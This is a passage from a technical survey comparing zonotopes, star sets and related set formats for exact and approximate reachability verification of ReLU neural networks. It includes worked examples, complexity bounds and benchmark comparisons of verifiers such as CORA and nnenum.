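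The format uses equations and a cut is an inequality, so the cut needs a slack variable: a new variable equal to the amount by which the inequality holds. Raghuraman and Koeln (2020), in *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*, give the resulting formula for a zonotope. The slack of the cut Hx ≤ g is s = g - Hx, which must be at least zero. Over the zonotope it is at most

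D = g - Hc + Σ |Hgⱼ|.

Every number between 0 and D has the form D(1 + η)/2 with η in [-1, 1], so η can serve as an additional coefficient. Setting s = D(1 + η)/2 and inserting x = c + Gξ gives

(HG)ξ + (D/2)η = g - Hc - D/2.

The matrix G gains a column of zeros for η, because this coefficient does not affect the point's position. For the diamond and the cut y₁ ≥ 0, D is 2 and the equation is -ξ₁ - ξ₂ + η = -1, so η = ξ₁ + ξ₂ - 1. The condition η ≥ -1 gives the cut ξ₁ + ξ₂ ≥ 0, and the condition η ≤ 1 always holds.

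The formula is valid only if the zonotope reaches the halfspace, so that D is not negative. *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis* (Chung, Dai and colleagues, 2021) applies it to all n neurons of a layer at once to write the exact ReLU image as a union of 2^n constrained zonotopes, one per on/off pattern, but its proposition omits this condition. The interval [1, 2] is its own ReLU image, but the cut x ≤ 0 gives D = -1. The formula then returns the point 1 instead of the empty set, and zeroing the coordinate adds a spurious output at 0, which the paper's emptiness test does not remove. The union still encloses the true image, but it is exact only if the program first discards the patterns with a negative D.

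### Star sets and constrained zonotopes are interchangeable

A constrained zonotope can be written as a star set with the same centre and generators. The star set's predicate contains the inequalities of the box and two opposite inequalities for each equation.

The other direction uses slack variables again. Take a star set {c + Vα : Cα ≤ d} with a bounded predicate.

1. For every coefficient, find an interval [lⱼ, uⱼ] that contains all its permitted values. If the input set was a box, its sides will do, since later cuts only shrink the range.
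2. Substitute αⱼ = (lⱼ + uⱼ)/2 + ξⱼ(uⱼ - lⱼ)/2, so that ξⱼ lies in [-1, 1]. This shifts the centre and rescales the basis vectors.
3. For each predicate row Cᵢα ≤ dᵢ other than those bounds, find an upper limit Dᵢ on its slack, add a coefficient ηᵢ in [-1, 1], and replace the row by the equation Cᵢα + Dᵢ(1 + ηᵢ)/2 = dᵢ, with α written in terms of ξ.
4. Give the generator matrix a column of zeros for every ηᵢ.

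Applying this to the right half of the diamond gives the equation above. The limits Dᵢ need not be tight, because a looser limit only allows slack values that no point of the set has.

Scott and colleagues proved that constrained zonotopes describe exactly the bounded convex polytopes, so star sets can express more only when a set is unbounded. For a ReLU network on a bounded input set, the two differ only in how they store the set. Koller and colleagues use the name "constrained zonotope" for a version with inequalities on the coefficients, which is a star set that stores its box separately. The verifier in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) starts from an ordinary zonotope and adds constraints as the analysis moves through the layers. Outside neural networks, *Certified Set Convergence for Piecewise Affine Systems* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses exact splitting with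 constrained zonotopes to follow a set of states across boundaries where a system's dynamics change.

A zonotope bundle, an alternative to the star set, stores a set as the intersection of several zonotopes. Bundles are closed under intersection, and a bundle can store the half-diamond as the diamond intersected with the box [0, 2] × [-2, 2]. But many-to-one affine maps can cause errors. For example, the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0) meet only at (0.5, 0.5). If a ReLU sets the first coordinate to zero, the exact image is the point (0, 0.5). Mapping the two segments separately sends both to the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1), so their intersection is that entire segment. A star set avoids this error because its predicate constrains the coefficients and does not change under the map.

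Constraints on continuous coefficients still give only convex sets. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) also allows coefficients that take only the values -1 and 1, and each setting of these selects one constrained zonotope. A single hybrid zonotope can store a whole network's input-output relation over a bounded region, using four continuous generators, one binary generator and three equations per neuron. For an ACAS Xu network, this comes to 1,200 continuous generators, 300 binary generators and 900 equations. The binary coefficients still have 2^300 possible settings, one for each on/off pattern, and answering an exact question about the set means solving a mixed-integer program instead of an LP.

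## How zonotope methods enclose the result of a ReLU

The two halves of a zonotope split at a ReLU are usually not zonotopes, so at an unstable neuron, most zonotope verifiers replace the ReLU with an affine function plus an error term instead of splitting the set. The result is a single zonotope that contains every true output, along with some points the network never produces.

### The smallest parallelogram around a ReLU

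Let y be the neuron's input and h = max(0, y) its output. In a zonotope, y has the form c + Σ gₖαₖ, and each αₖ can take any value in [-1, 1] independently of the others. The smallest and largest values of y are therefore

l = c - Σ |gₖ| and u = c + Σ |gₖ|.

If l ≥ 0, the program sets h = y, and if u ≤ 0, it sets h = 0. Both are exact. If l < 0 < u, the program adds a new coefficient α_new with range [-1, 1] and sets

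h = λy + m + e·α_new.

For each y, this allows h to take any value in an interval of length 2e. The allowed pairs (y, h) form a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ, which must contain the graph of the ReLU between l and u.

The lower side must not rise above the graph, so at best it touches the kink at (0, 0), with a slope between 0 and 1. The upper side must clear both ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), which requires 2e ≥ -λl and 2e ≥ (1 - λ)u. Raising λ increases the first bound and lowers the second, so the height is smallest where they are equal:

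λ = u/(u - l) and 2e = -ul/(u - l).

The lower side passes through the origin, so m = e. The offset and the new generator then have the same size, μ = -ul/(2(u - l)), and the formula becomes

h = λy + μ + μ·α_new.

Each unstable neuron adds one generator in this way.

The parallelogram has area -ul. The smallest convex set containing the graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which has half that area. A zonotope containing a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area, so no zonotope in this plane that contains the graph has a smaller area than the parallelogram.

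The formula comes from *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, where it replaced AI2's slower and looser ReLU step. It is optimal only in the plane of one neuron's input and output. According to Singh and colleagues, minimising the volume of the whole zonotope would take too much computation, and the program could no longer treat each neuron separately. Albarghouthi points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that the parallelogram includes negative outputs, which the box with 0 ≤ h ≤ u excludes despite its larger area.

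### The two-neuron example

In the running example, y₁ = α₁ + α₂ and y₂ = α₁ - α₂, and both range over [-2, 2]. The slope is 2/4 = 1/2 and the new term is 4/8 = 1/2, so

h₁ = 1/2 + α₁/2 + α₂/2 + α₃/2,
h₂ = 1/2 + α₁/2 - α₂/2 + α₄/2.

Each output ranges over [-1, 2] in the enclosure. The enclosure is an octagon of area 7, formed by cutting the four corners off the square [-1, 2]². The exact image is a triangle of area 2.

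Still, this enclosure can prove that h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 3, which the smaller square [0, 2]² cannot. The sum equals 1 + α₁ + α₃/2 + α₄/2, which is at most 3. The octagon gives this tighter bound because its formulas for the two outputs share α₁ and α₂, while the square bounds each output separately.

### How the surplus passes into later layers

The next affine map multiplies the generators for α₃ and α₄ by its weights, so the surplus becomes part of the next layer's input. This surplus can also make stable neurons look unstable. Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives h₁ + h₂ - 2.5. The true range is [-2.5, -0.5], so its output is always zero, but the enclosure gives [-3.5, 0.5]. The program therefore treats the neuron as unstable, adds a fifth generator, and returns an output range of [-0.4375, 0.5].

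Depth makes this worse. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a network's output zonotope becomes its input at the next time step. All enclosures stayed finite with three layers, but with eight layers the median size passed 10⁶ after eleven steps and reached 2.9 × 10³⁷ after thirty. The ReLU steps may not be the only cause, because the program also reduced the number of generators after every step, which can enlarge the enclosure too.

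### The triangle relaxation

A star set can store the triangle itself. Albarghouthi makes h a new coefficient and adds three constraints: h ≥ 0, h ≥ y and h ≤ u(y - l)/(u - l). The parallelogram enforces the third but cannot enforce both of the first two, because its lower side is straight and the ReLU's graph has a kink. In the example, the two triangles give the square [0, 2]² without the corner where h₁ + h₂ > 3. This set has an area of 3.5, half that of the octagon, although the largest value of h₁ + h₂ is still 3. But finding exact ranges now requires solving linear programs. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, bounded the error that rounding the weights and activations introduces in ACAS Xu networks. Adding h ≥ 0 and h ≥ y, with similar constraints for the rounding, cut the average width of their bounds from 361.1 to 230.0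 but raised the average time from 0.002 to 0.382 seconds.

### Splitting the inputs instead of the neurons

The parallelogram's advantage is that it takes little computation. The work for each neuron grows linearly with the number of generators. Singh and colleagues proved 97% of the robustness properties they tested on an image classifier with 88,500 hidden units, in 133 seconds on average, though the network had been trained for robustness. When an enclosure is too loose for a proof, the method is fast enough to make it practical to divide the input set and repeat the computation on each part.

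Smaller input sets give narrower ranges, so fewer neurons are unstable and the remaining parallelograms shrink. Over the whole input square, the bound on h₁ + h₂ is 3. Cutting the square at x₁ = 0 lowers it to 8/3, and cutting both halves at x₂ = 0 lowers it to 5/2. The true maximum is 2. (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* works through the quarter [0, 1]² with the same weights and obtains 3 instead of 5/2, because its new term is 1/2 where the smallest parallelogram needs only 1/4.)

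Repeated splitting brings the bound as close to 2 as one likes, but never exactly to 2, because the bound on a small square of width w at the corner (1, 1) is 2 + w/2. If the rule forbids sums of 2.01 or more, the program finishes after finitely many splits. If it forbids all sums above 2, the network is safe, but some part of the input set always remains unproved.

*Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) turns this into a theorem about a procedure that alternates between searching for a counterexample, enclosing the outputs and splitting the inputs. The procedure always terminates under these conditions:

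- The input set is bounded.
- Every split shrinks the diameter of both parts by at least some fixed factor.
- The diameter of the output enclosure is at most a constant times the diameter of the input set, which holds for zonotopes.
- The search accepts any input that comes within a chosen margin δ > 0 of breaking the rule.

Once a part of the input set is small enough, the enclosure of its outputs is small too. If that enclosure still touches the forbidden set, all of the part's outputs are within δ of the forbidden set, so the search can return any input from that part. The procedure therefore either proves that the rule holds or returns an input that breaks it or comes within δ of breaking it. This guarantee is called δ-completeness.

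Halving the widest side of a box meets the second condition. In n dimensions, that side contributes at least 1/n of the squared diagonal, and halving it removes three quarters of this contribution. ZoPE, a zonotope verifier described in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022), splits its boxes this way.

The number of inputs limits input splitting. Halving every input once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network but about 10²³⁶ for an image with 784 pixels. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) recommends input splitting mainly for low-dimensional inputs, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls splitting on neurons far more efficient when there are many inputs. However, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that input splits have the advantage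 of tightening the ranges in all layers, while a split on a neuron may leave the layers before it unchanged.

An enclosure-based verifier can also split on neurons, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes, but a plain zonotope can use only half of the information from each split. In the positive case, it can represent h = y exactly but not the restriction y ≥ 0. If we fix both neurons of the example as positive, the result is the whole diamond, including the impossible output (-2, 0), and no neurons are left to split. *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out more generally that valid bounds on every possible subproblem do not always make a method complete.

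*Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (Kopetzki and Günnemann, 2020) recovers part of the restriction by enclosing the piece in each quadrant in its own zonotope with shortened generators. Its formula shortens a generator only if moving along it from an extreme point of the set can leave the quadrant. For the diamond, such a move reaches the boundary but does not cross it, so the formula returns the diamond unchanged. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to treat the neurons with the largest triangles exactly and relaxes the rest.

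### Carrying the unsafe outputs back to the inputs

Koller and colleagues need fewer splits because their program also uses the pull-back of the forbidden outputs to discard inputs that it has already proved safe. Write the output enclosure as c + Gα + Eγ, where α contains the coefficients of the input set and γ those added at unstable neurons, and let eⱼ be the columns of E. For a forbidden halfspace Hx ≤ g, every unsafe input satisfies

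(HG)α ≤ g - Hc + Σ |Heⱼ|.

This is the formula for cutting a star set with a halfspace, plus a last term that allows for the enclosure error. The program then encloses the outputs for only the inputs that satisfy the inequality and repeats the step. Restricting the inputs gives narrower ranges and smaller errors.

Suppose that sums of 2.5 or more are unsafe in the running example. In the first pass, h₁ + h₂ is at most α₁ + 2, so an unsafe input must have α₁ ≥ 1/2. Since α₁ is x₁, this eliminates three quarters of the input square. On the remaining strip, y₁ and y₂ range over [-1/2, 2], the slope is 0.8 and the new term is 0.2. The sum is now at most 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so two passes prove the layer safe without any splits. Splitting the square into quarters would not have proved it safe, because the bound would be exactly 2.5.

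After the first reduction, the output zonotope encloses the outputs of the inputs that might still be unsafe, rather than the full reachable set. This is enough to decide safety but not to describe all the outputs the network can produce.

The complete algorithm keeps a queue of input sets and processes each as follows:

1. Enclose the outputs in a zonotope. If it misses the forbidden set, this input set is safe.
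2. Otherwise, set every coefficient to 1 or -1 according to its effect on the unsafe constraint, read off the corresponding input, and run the network on it. If the output is unsafe, stop with a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, split the set at an input or at an unstable neuron, shrink both parts as above, and put them in the queue.

The program estimates how much each input and each ReLU error contributes to the size of the output zonotope, then splits on the one that contributes most.

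The constraints on α turn the input set into a polytope, which the program encloses in a box so that it can continue with plain zonotopes. Computing the box's exact sides would take two linear programs per coefficient. The program instead solves each inequality for one coefficient at a time, setting the others to whichever ends of their ranges give the loosest bound. On 45 ACAS Xu problems, this cut the average time from 823.3 seconds to 1.0 second, while the average number of subproblems rose only from 277.0 to 277.6.

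Without linear programs, the algorithm consists entirely of matrix operations, which a GPU can carry out for many subproblems at once. On a sentence-classification benchmark, the longest run took 14.7 seconds on a CPU handling one subproblem at a time and 1.5 seconds on a GPU handling 1,024 at once.

### Results against other verifiers

Koller and colleagues built the method into CORA, a MATLAB toolbox, and compared it with the five best tools of VNN-COMP 2024, an international competition for neural network verifiers. One of the five, nnenum, uses star sets. The table gives the percentage of problems that each tool decided, either by finding a proof or by finding a counterexample.

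| Benchmark | CORA | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (acasxu) | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.5 |
| Condition-based maintenance (collins-rul-cnn) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Image classification (cora) | 81.1 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 14.4 |
| Distribution shift (dist-shift) | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.8 | no result |
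| Aircraft taxiing (linearizenn) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| Image classification (metaroom) | 97.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 53.0 | 46.0 |
| Sentence classification (safenlp) | 89.2 | 100.0 | 90.5 | 79.9 | 62.5 | 89.2 |
| Lattice networks (tllverifybench) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 56.2 |

CORA matches the best score on four of the eight benchmarks, even though it ran on a laptop and the other scores come from the competition's more powerful servers. Its largest shortfall is on safenlp, where it found almost as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (652 against 659) but far fewer proofs (311 against 421). The star-set tool does about as well as CORA on acasxu and safenlp but much worse on both image benchmarks. The scores are for whole programs, so they do not isolate the effect of the set representation.

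In a comparison of CORA with and without the input reduction, the reduction cut the average number of subproblems from 4,401.8 to 1,529.2 on safenlp and from 1,611.2 to 651.5 on acasxu. However, it made the average run slower on the three benchmarks with at most five inputs. On two of these, acasxu and linearizenn, plain splitting is already fast. On the third, tllverifybench, the average time rose from 18.7 to 36.1 seconds because the reduction only lowered the average number of subproblems from 117.6 to 110.8, which did not make up for the extra computation. On the cora benchmark, the reduction raised the share of decided problems from 40.0% to 81.1%, but all of the gain came from counterexamples, and the number of proofs stayed at 18.

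Within 50 iterations on safenlp, the counterexample search found 647 counterexamples, while the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that follows the network's gradient, found 257. That is about two and a half times as many, though Koller and colleagues describe it as 60.3% more.

Later zonotope work makes further use of shared coefficients. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train a network whose output is zero on a boundary between the safe and unsafe states of a system. They enclose this boundary in a union of zonotopes by carrying the condition "output equals zero" back to the inputs with the same formula and splitting recursively. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* propagates three zonotopes through one network, two for a pair of nearby inputs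 and one for the difference between them. Because the three share coefficients, the bound on the difference is tighter than one found by subtracting two separate enclosures. The method handles networks with 500 ReLU neurons, while the previous best for global robustness of this kind was 15.

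## How large each representation grows

The cost of an affine map, a cut or a range query depends on how many numbers describe the set. Let n be the dimension of the current layer, m the number of generators and p the number of rows in a star set's predicate. Kochdumper and Althoff count n numbers for each vertex of a polytope and n + 1 for each facet. (A facet is a face with one dimension less than the polytope, such as a side of a polygon.) Counting zonotopes and star sets in the same way gives:

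| Format | Stored data | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | centre and m generators | n(m + 1) |
| Star set | centre, m generators and p predicate rows | (n + p)(m + 1) |
| Vertex representation | q corners | nq |
| Halfspace polytope | h inequalities or equalities | (n + 1)h |

The first layer of an ACAS Xu network maps a box of 5 inputs to 50 neurons. If the layer's weight matrix has full column rank, the image of the box takes 50 × 6 = 300 numbers as a zonotope. A star set adds 10 predicate rows of 6 numbers each, for a total of 360. Listing the image's 32 corners takes 1,600 numbers. The halfspace form has 10 inequalities and 45 equalities with 51 numbers each, or 2,805 in total.

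Most of those 2,805 numbers can be zeros, which the program doesn't need to store. If it solves the equalities for 45 of the coordinates, each equality needs only six numbers, and the ten inequalities involve only the other five coordinates. The total is then 330, slightly less than for the star set. The result is effectively a star set whose coefficients are the values of five of the neurons.

A box of 784 pixel values has 1,568 inequalities but 2^784 corners, about 10^236, so its vertex list is too large to store. Its image in a first layer of 100 neurons takes 100 × 785 = 78,500 numbers as a zonotope. A star set needs those numbers plus its predicate, which takes another 1,230,880 if all 1,568 rows are written out in full, but only 1,568 if it is stored as a lower and an upper bound for each coefficient.

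### Growth along one path

Each split adds one row to each half's predicate and leaves the number of generators unchanged. Tran and colleagues conclude that the number of constraints in a star set grows at most linearly with the number of neurons. A star set for an ACAS Xu network starts with ten rows and can gain at most 300, each with six numbers.

A zonotope enclosure gains one generator per unstable neuron, and each generator has one entry per neuron of the current layer. A star set enclosure that uses the triangle relaxation gains one coefficient and three predicate rows per unstable neuron. The table shows the worst case after the sixth ACAS Xu layer, with all 300 neurons unstable and every matrix written out in full.

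| Set | Generators | Constraints | Numbers for one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star set | 5 | 310 inequalities | 2,160 |
| Exact constrained zonotope | 305 | 300 equations | 107,100 |
| Zonotope enclosure | 305 | none | 15,300 |
| Star-set enclosure (triangles) | 305 | 910 inequalities | 293,760 |

An exact star set can take less memory than a zonotope enclosure of the same network, even though a zonotope is the simpler format. In an exact star set, every neuron's value is an affine function of the five inputs, so five coefficients are enough. An enclosure needs another coefficient for each unstable neuron, because the neuron's output is no longer a function of the earlier coefficients. In a star-set enclosure, each unstable neuron adds both rows and columns to the predicate, so the predicate's size grows quadratically with the number of unstable neurons.

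The constrained zonotope describes the same piece as the exact star set but is larger, because each cut adds a slack coefficient, which adds a zero to every other row. Each equation has only seven nonzero numbers, and storing just those reduces the total to 2,400.

### The number of sets

The table omits the number of sets. An enclosure is a single set, while exact propagation produces one for every on/off pattern that occurs. On each piece, the layers applied so far compute an affine function of the inputs, so the bound of 2,369,936 regions for the first ACAS Xu layer also limits how many parts each later layer can cut a piece into. Over six layers this gives at most 2,369,936^6 pieces, or about 2 × 10^38, far fewer than the 2^300 conceivable on/off patterns.

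Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) give the general form of this bound in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most w neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of w^((ℓ-1)d) linear regions. They also prove that methods that enumerate these regions are essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a standard conjecture that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT has no subexponential algorithm).

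A program can process a large number of pieces without using much memory. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues computes all the sets of one layer before it starts the next, so it must store them all at once. A program that follows one half of each split to the end of the network before returning to the other stores at most one waiting half for each split on its current path. For ACAS Xu that is at most 301 star sets at a time, or about 650,000 numbers, which fit in a few megabytes. The number of pieces then determines the running time.

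### Small star sets with exponentially many facets

The diamond of the running example belongs to a family called cross-polytopes, the sets with |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1 (the diamond is twice the size). Without absolute values, this condition becomes the 2^n inequalities

±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± xₙ ≤ 1,

one for each choice of signs. None of them is redundant. To see this, pick a choice of signs and take the point whose coordinates have those signs and a size slightly above 1/n. This point violates the inequality with the same signs and satisfies all the others.

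Now add a variable tᵢ for each coordinate and require

-tᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every i, and t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ 1.

This system has 2n + 1 inequalities in 2n variables. If x is in the cross-polytope, then tᵢ = |xᵢ| satisfies the system. Conversely, any solution has |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ 1. Dropping the t-coordinates therefore gives the cross-polytope. *Lifts of Convex Sets and Cone Factorizations* (Gouveia, Parrilo and Thomas, 2011) motivates the study of descriptions with extra variables using this example, with t₁ + … + tₙ = 1 in place of the inequality. In 50 dimensions, a star set with x and t as its coefficients has 101 predicate rows, while the halfspace form has about 10^15 inequalities.

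A cross-polytope has only 2n corners, so its vertex list is short as well. Any vertex list can be turned into a star set by using the corners as generators and the weights λ as coefficients, with a predicate that requires the weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1. Kaibel (2011), in *Extended Formulations in Combinatorial Optimization*, illustrates this with the four-dimensional cross-polytope, which has 16 facets but is the projection of a simplex with 8.

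For some polytopes, the lists of corners and facets are both long. The permutahedron, the convex hull of all rearrangements of the vector (1, 2, …, n), has n! corners and 2^n - 2 facets. *Lifting for Simplicity* (Fawzi, Gouveia and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the projection of a polytope with n² inequalities. For n = 10, the permutahedron has 3,628,800 corners and 1,022 facets, while the polytope that projects onto it has 100 inequalities. The permutahedron is also a zonotope with one generator for each pair of coordinates, so for n = 10 a program can store it as a center and 45 generators, or 460 numbers.

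Zonotopes in general can have very many corners and facets. Kochdumper and Althoff give these upper bounds for m generators in n dimensions, where m is at least n and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a:

- at most 2[C(m-1, 0) + C(m-1, 1) + … + C(m-1, n-1)] vertices,
- at most 2C(m, n-1) facets.

The vertex bound has been rediscovered many times, according to *Convex Combinatorial Optimization*. Both bounds are exact if every set of n generators is linearly independent. The octagon that encloses the running example's output has four generators in the plane, and both bounds equal 8.

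With n fixed, both bounds grow like m^(n-1). A zonotope enclosure of the five ACAS Xu outputs with 305 generators takes 1,530 numbers to store, but it can have about 707 million vertices and as many facets. The image of the 784-pixel box in a layer of 100 neurons can have about 10^128 of each. If a halfspace list has to be that long, improving Fourier–Motzkin elimination cannot shorten it.

### Extended formulations and AH-polytopes

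In optimisation, an extended formulation, or lift, describes a polytope as the projection of a higher-dimensional polyhedron. A star set is an extended formulation in which the map α → c + Vα projects the polyhedron {α : Cα ≤ d}. Kaibel measures the size of an extended formulation by its number of inequalities alone, because equations can be used to eliminate variables and there is never a need for more variables than inequalities. The extension complexity of a polytope is the size of its smallest extended formulation.

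Kaibel also explains a simple lower bound on this size. Each face of the polytope corresponds to a different face of the polyhedron that projects onto it, and each face of that polyhedron is determined by which inequalities hold with equality. A star set with p predicate rows therefore has at most 2^p faces. The 50-dimensional cross-polytope has 3^50 + 1 faces (counting the empty face and the polytope itself), so any star set for it needs at least 80 rows. The star set described above uses 101.

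Lifting does not always give a small description. The matching polytope of a complete graph on k nodes has one corner for each set of edges that share no endpoints. Rothvoß proved in 2014 that every extended formulation of this polytope has size exponential in k. *Extension Complexity of Independent Set Polytopes* (2016) recounts this result and similar ones.

Exact propagation can still handle such polytopes, because the network itself provides the extended formulation. If the input set has p₀ inequalities and the network has N neurons, every piece of the reachable set is a star set with at most p₀ + N predicate rows, however many facets it has. A matching polytope can appear as a piece only if the network or the input description is exponentially large in k.

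Control theorists call the same format an AH-polytope. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019) defines an AH-polytope as an affine image of a bounded halfspace polytope, which makes it a star set with a bounded linear predicate. The paper also gives a formula for converting an AH-polytope to halfspace form when the columns of its generator matrix are linearly independent. The formula is correct for square matrices, but it omits the equalities when the matrix has more rows than columns. For the segment from (-1, -2) to (1, 2), which has the single generator (1, 2), it returns the infinite strip |y₁ + 2y₂| ≤ 5. For the ACAS Xu layer, it would omit all 45 equalities.

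### Redundant rows and comparisons between sets

Predicate rows accumulate along a path, and many can become redundant. In the running example, the piece with both neurons on has six rows, four for the input square and one for each of the cuts -α₁ - α₂ ≤ 0 and -α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0. The two cuts are together equivalent to |α₂| ≤ α₁. With α₁ ≤ 1, they define the triangle, so the other three rows of the square are redundant.

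A new row is never redundant when the program adds it, because a cut at an unstable neuron always removes part of the set. Later cuts can make the row redundant. It then stays redundant, because further cuts only shrink the set, so the program can delete it permanently. Checking whether a row is redundant takes one linear program, so checking every row of an ACAS Xu piece with 310 rows takes 310 linear programs. The program has to delete rows one at a time, because two identical rows each make the other redundant.

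Whether to prune is a question of speed. Redundant rows don't change the set, but they make every later linear program larger.

The compact format also makes it harder to compare two sets. A verifier could discard a piece that lies inside another if it could detect the containment. To test whether a set lies inside a halfspace polytope, the verifier can maximise the left-hand side of each of the polytope's inequalities over the set. This also works when the inner set is a star set, and it is enough for checking outputs against a list of permitted values. But if the outer set is a star set, its facets are unknown, and testing containment is coNP-hard, even when both sets are zonotopes. Sadraddini and Tedrake replace this test with a single linear program whose size grows linearly with the number of inequalities in each set. If the program has a solution, the inner set is contained in the outer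 one, but it may still be contained if the program has no solution.

### Replacing star sets with boxes

Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, reduced the stored data much further by giving up the predicate. They trained a neural network to predict the reachable set of a car one time step ahead. The car's state has six variables, such as position and speed. The training data came from NNV, which uses star sets. They put the size of a star set at around 10^5 numbers, too many for the network to learn from, and replaced it with a zonotope of 2n numbers for n state variables, or 12 for the car.

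The paper's zonotope is a box, with one centre and one radius per variable. The paper justifies this form by the linear independence of the generators, but the diamond's two generators are also linearly independent, and the diamond is not a box with sides parallel to the axes. A general zonotope with six generators in six dimensions takes 42 numbers. The paper's definition of a star set also has six generators, so each predicate row adds seven numbers, and a star set of 10^5 numbers would require about 14,000 rows.

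In 100 random runs with a single car, the trained network took 0.099 seconds per step and NNV took 10.25. After five steps, the network's predicted range of positions covered 95.1% of NNV's range on average, and 98.5% of the predicted range lay inside NNV's. Although all the network's safety verdicts agreed with NNV's, its predicted set leaves out positions that NNV includes, so the set is not an enclosure and cannot prove that the car is safe.

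These percentages do not measure the precision lost by replacing star sets with boxes. Fan and colleagues converted NNV's star sets to boxes after every step, so both sides of the comparison include that loss. The loss depends on the set's shape and can be large. For example, the smallest box around a six-dimensional cross-polytope has 720 times the polytope's volume.

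## Linear programs and the cost of questions about each set

Exact propagation needs a range query at every neuron and an emptiness check after the last layer. Finding a range takes only sums or comparisons for a zonotope or a vertex list, but two linear programs (LPs) for a halfspace polytope or a star set. A path through an ACAS Xu network passes 300 neurons, so it needs up to 600 LPs, although paths that begin the same way share the LPs for that part. According to Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, these LPs are the bottleneck of exact propagation once the rest of the code is efficient.

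### Ranges, emptiness and membership

For a zonotope, the smallest and largest values of coordinate i are given by the same sum that bounds the input of a ReLU in an enclosure:

c_i ± Σ_j |G_ij|.

For any other linear function v·x, the centre becomes v·c and the terms become |v·g_j|. (The version printed by Bak and colleagues adds up entries of v where it should add up generators.)

A linear function on a bounded polytope reaches its maximum and minimum at vertices, so one scan of a vertex list finds the range of a coordinate y_i. For a halfspace polytope, linear programs find this range by maximising and minimising y_i subject to Ay ≤ b. For a star set, they maximise and minimise c_i + Σ_j V_ij α_j subject to Cα ≤ d.

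The last two cases each take two LPs, but the LPs differ in size. A star set's LP has one variable per coefficient, so it has five variables in every layer of an ACAS Xu network. A halfspace polytope's LP has one variable per neuron, so it has 50 variables in a hidden layer unless the program first uses equalities to eliminate most of them.

| Format | Range of one coordinate | Is the set empty? | Does it contain a given point? |
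|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | a sum over the generators | never | one LP |
| Vertex list | a scan of the corners | only if the list is empty | one LP |
| Halfspace polytope | two LPs | one LP | a check of each inequality |
| Star set | two LPs | one LP | one LP |

A zonotope always contains its centre, so it is never empty. A star set is empty exactly when no α satisfies its predicate, so the test for emptiness uses only the predicate. Membership is easiest to test for a halfspace polytope, where the program substitutes the point into each inequality. In the other formats, it has to find coefficients or weights that produce the point.

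Checking whether a star set overlaps the forbidden outputs U takes one LP, to find an α that satisfies the predicate and whose output satisfies U's inequalities. For a zonotope, the range formula is enough if U is a single halfspace. If U has several inequalities, the zonotope may overlap each halfspace but not their intersection, so an exact test needs an LP. For example, the diamond |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2 contains points with y₁ ≥ 1.5 and points with y₂ ≥ 1.5, but no point that satisfies both.

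### Containment

Containment is easy to test if the outer set is a halfspace polytope, because each inequality requires only one maximisation over the inner set. It is also easy if the inner set is given as a list of vertices, because a convex outer set that contains the vertices contains the whole polytope. Neither shortcut is available when both sets are zonotopes or both are star sets, and the test is then coNP-hard.

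For zonotopes, the range formula shows where the difficulty comes from. Let Z have centre c and generators g_j, and let Z′ have centre c′ and generators g′_j. Z lies inside Z′ exactly when, in every direction v, Z reaches no further than Z′. This means that the function

f(v) = v·(c - c′) + Σ |v·g_j| - Σ |v·g′_j|

is never positive. Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(-t), f is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and input v. Containment between zonotopes is therefore itself a network verification problem, and Froese and colleagues use this correspondence to prove it hard.

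In two dimensions the test is simple. Take the square [-1, 1]² as Z and the diamond as Z′. Then

f(v) = |v₁| + |v₂| - |v₁ + v₂| - |v₁ - v₂| = |v₁| + |v₂| - 2·max(|v₁|, |v₂|),

which is never positive, so the diamond contains the square. Exchanging the two sets reverses the sign of f. It is then positive at v = (1, 0), because the diamond extends to y₁ = 2 and the square only to 1.

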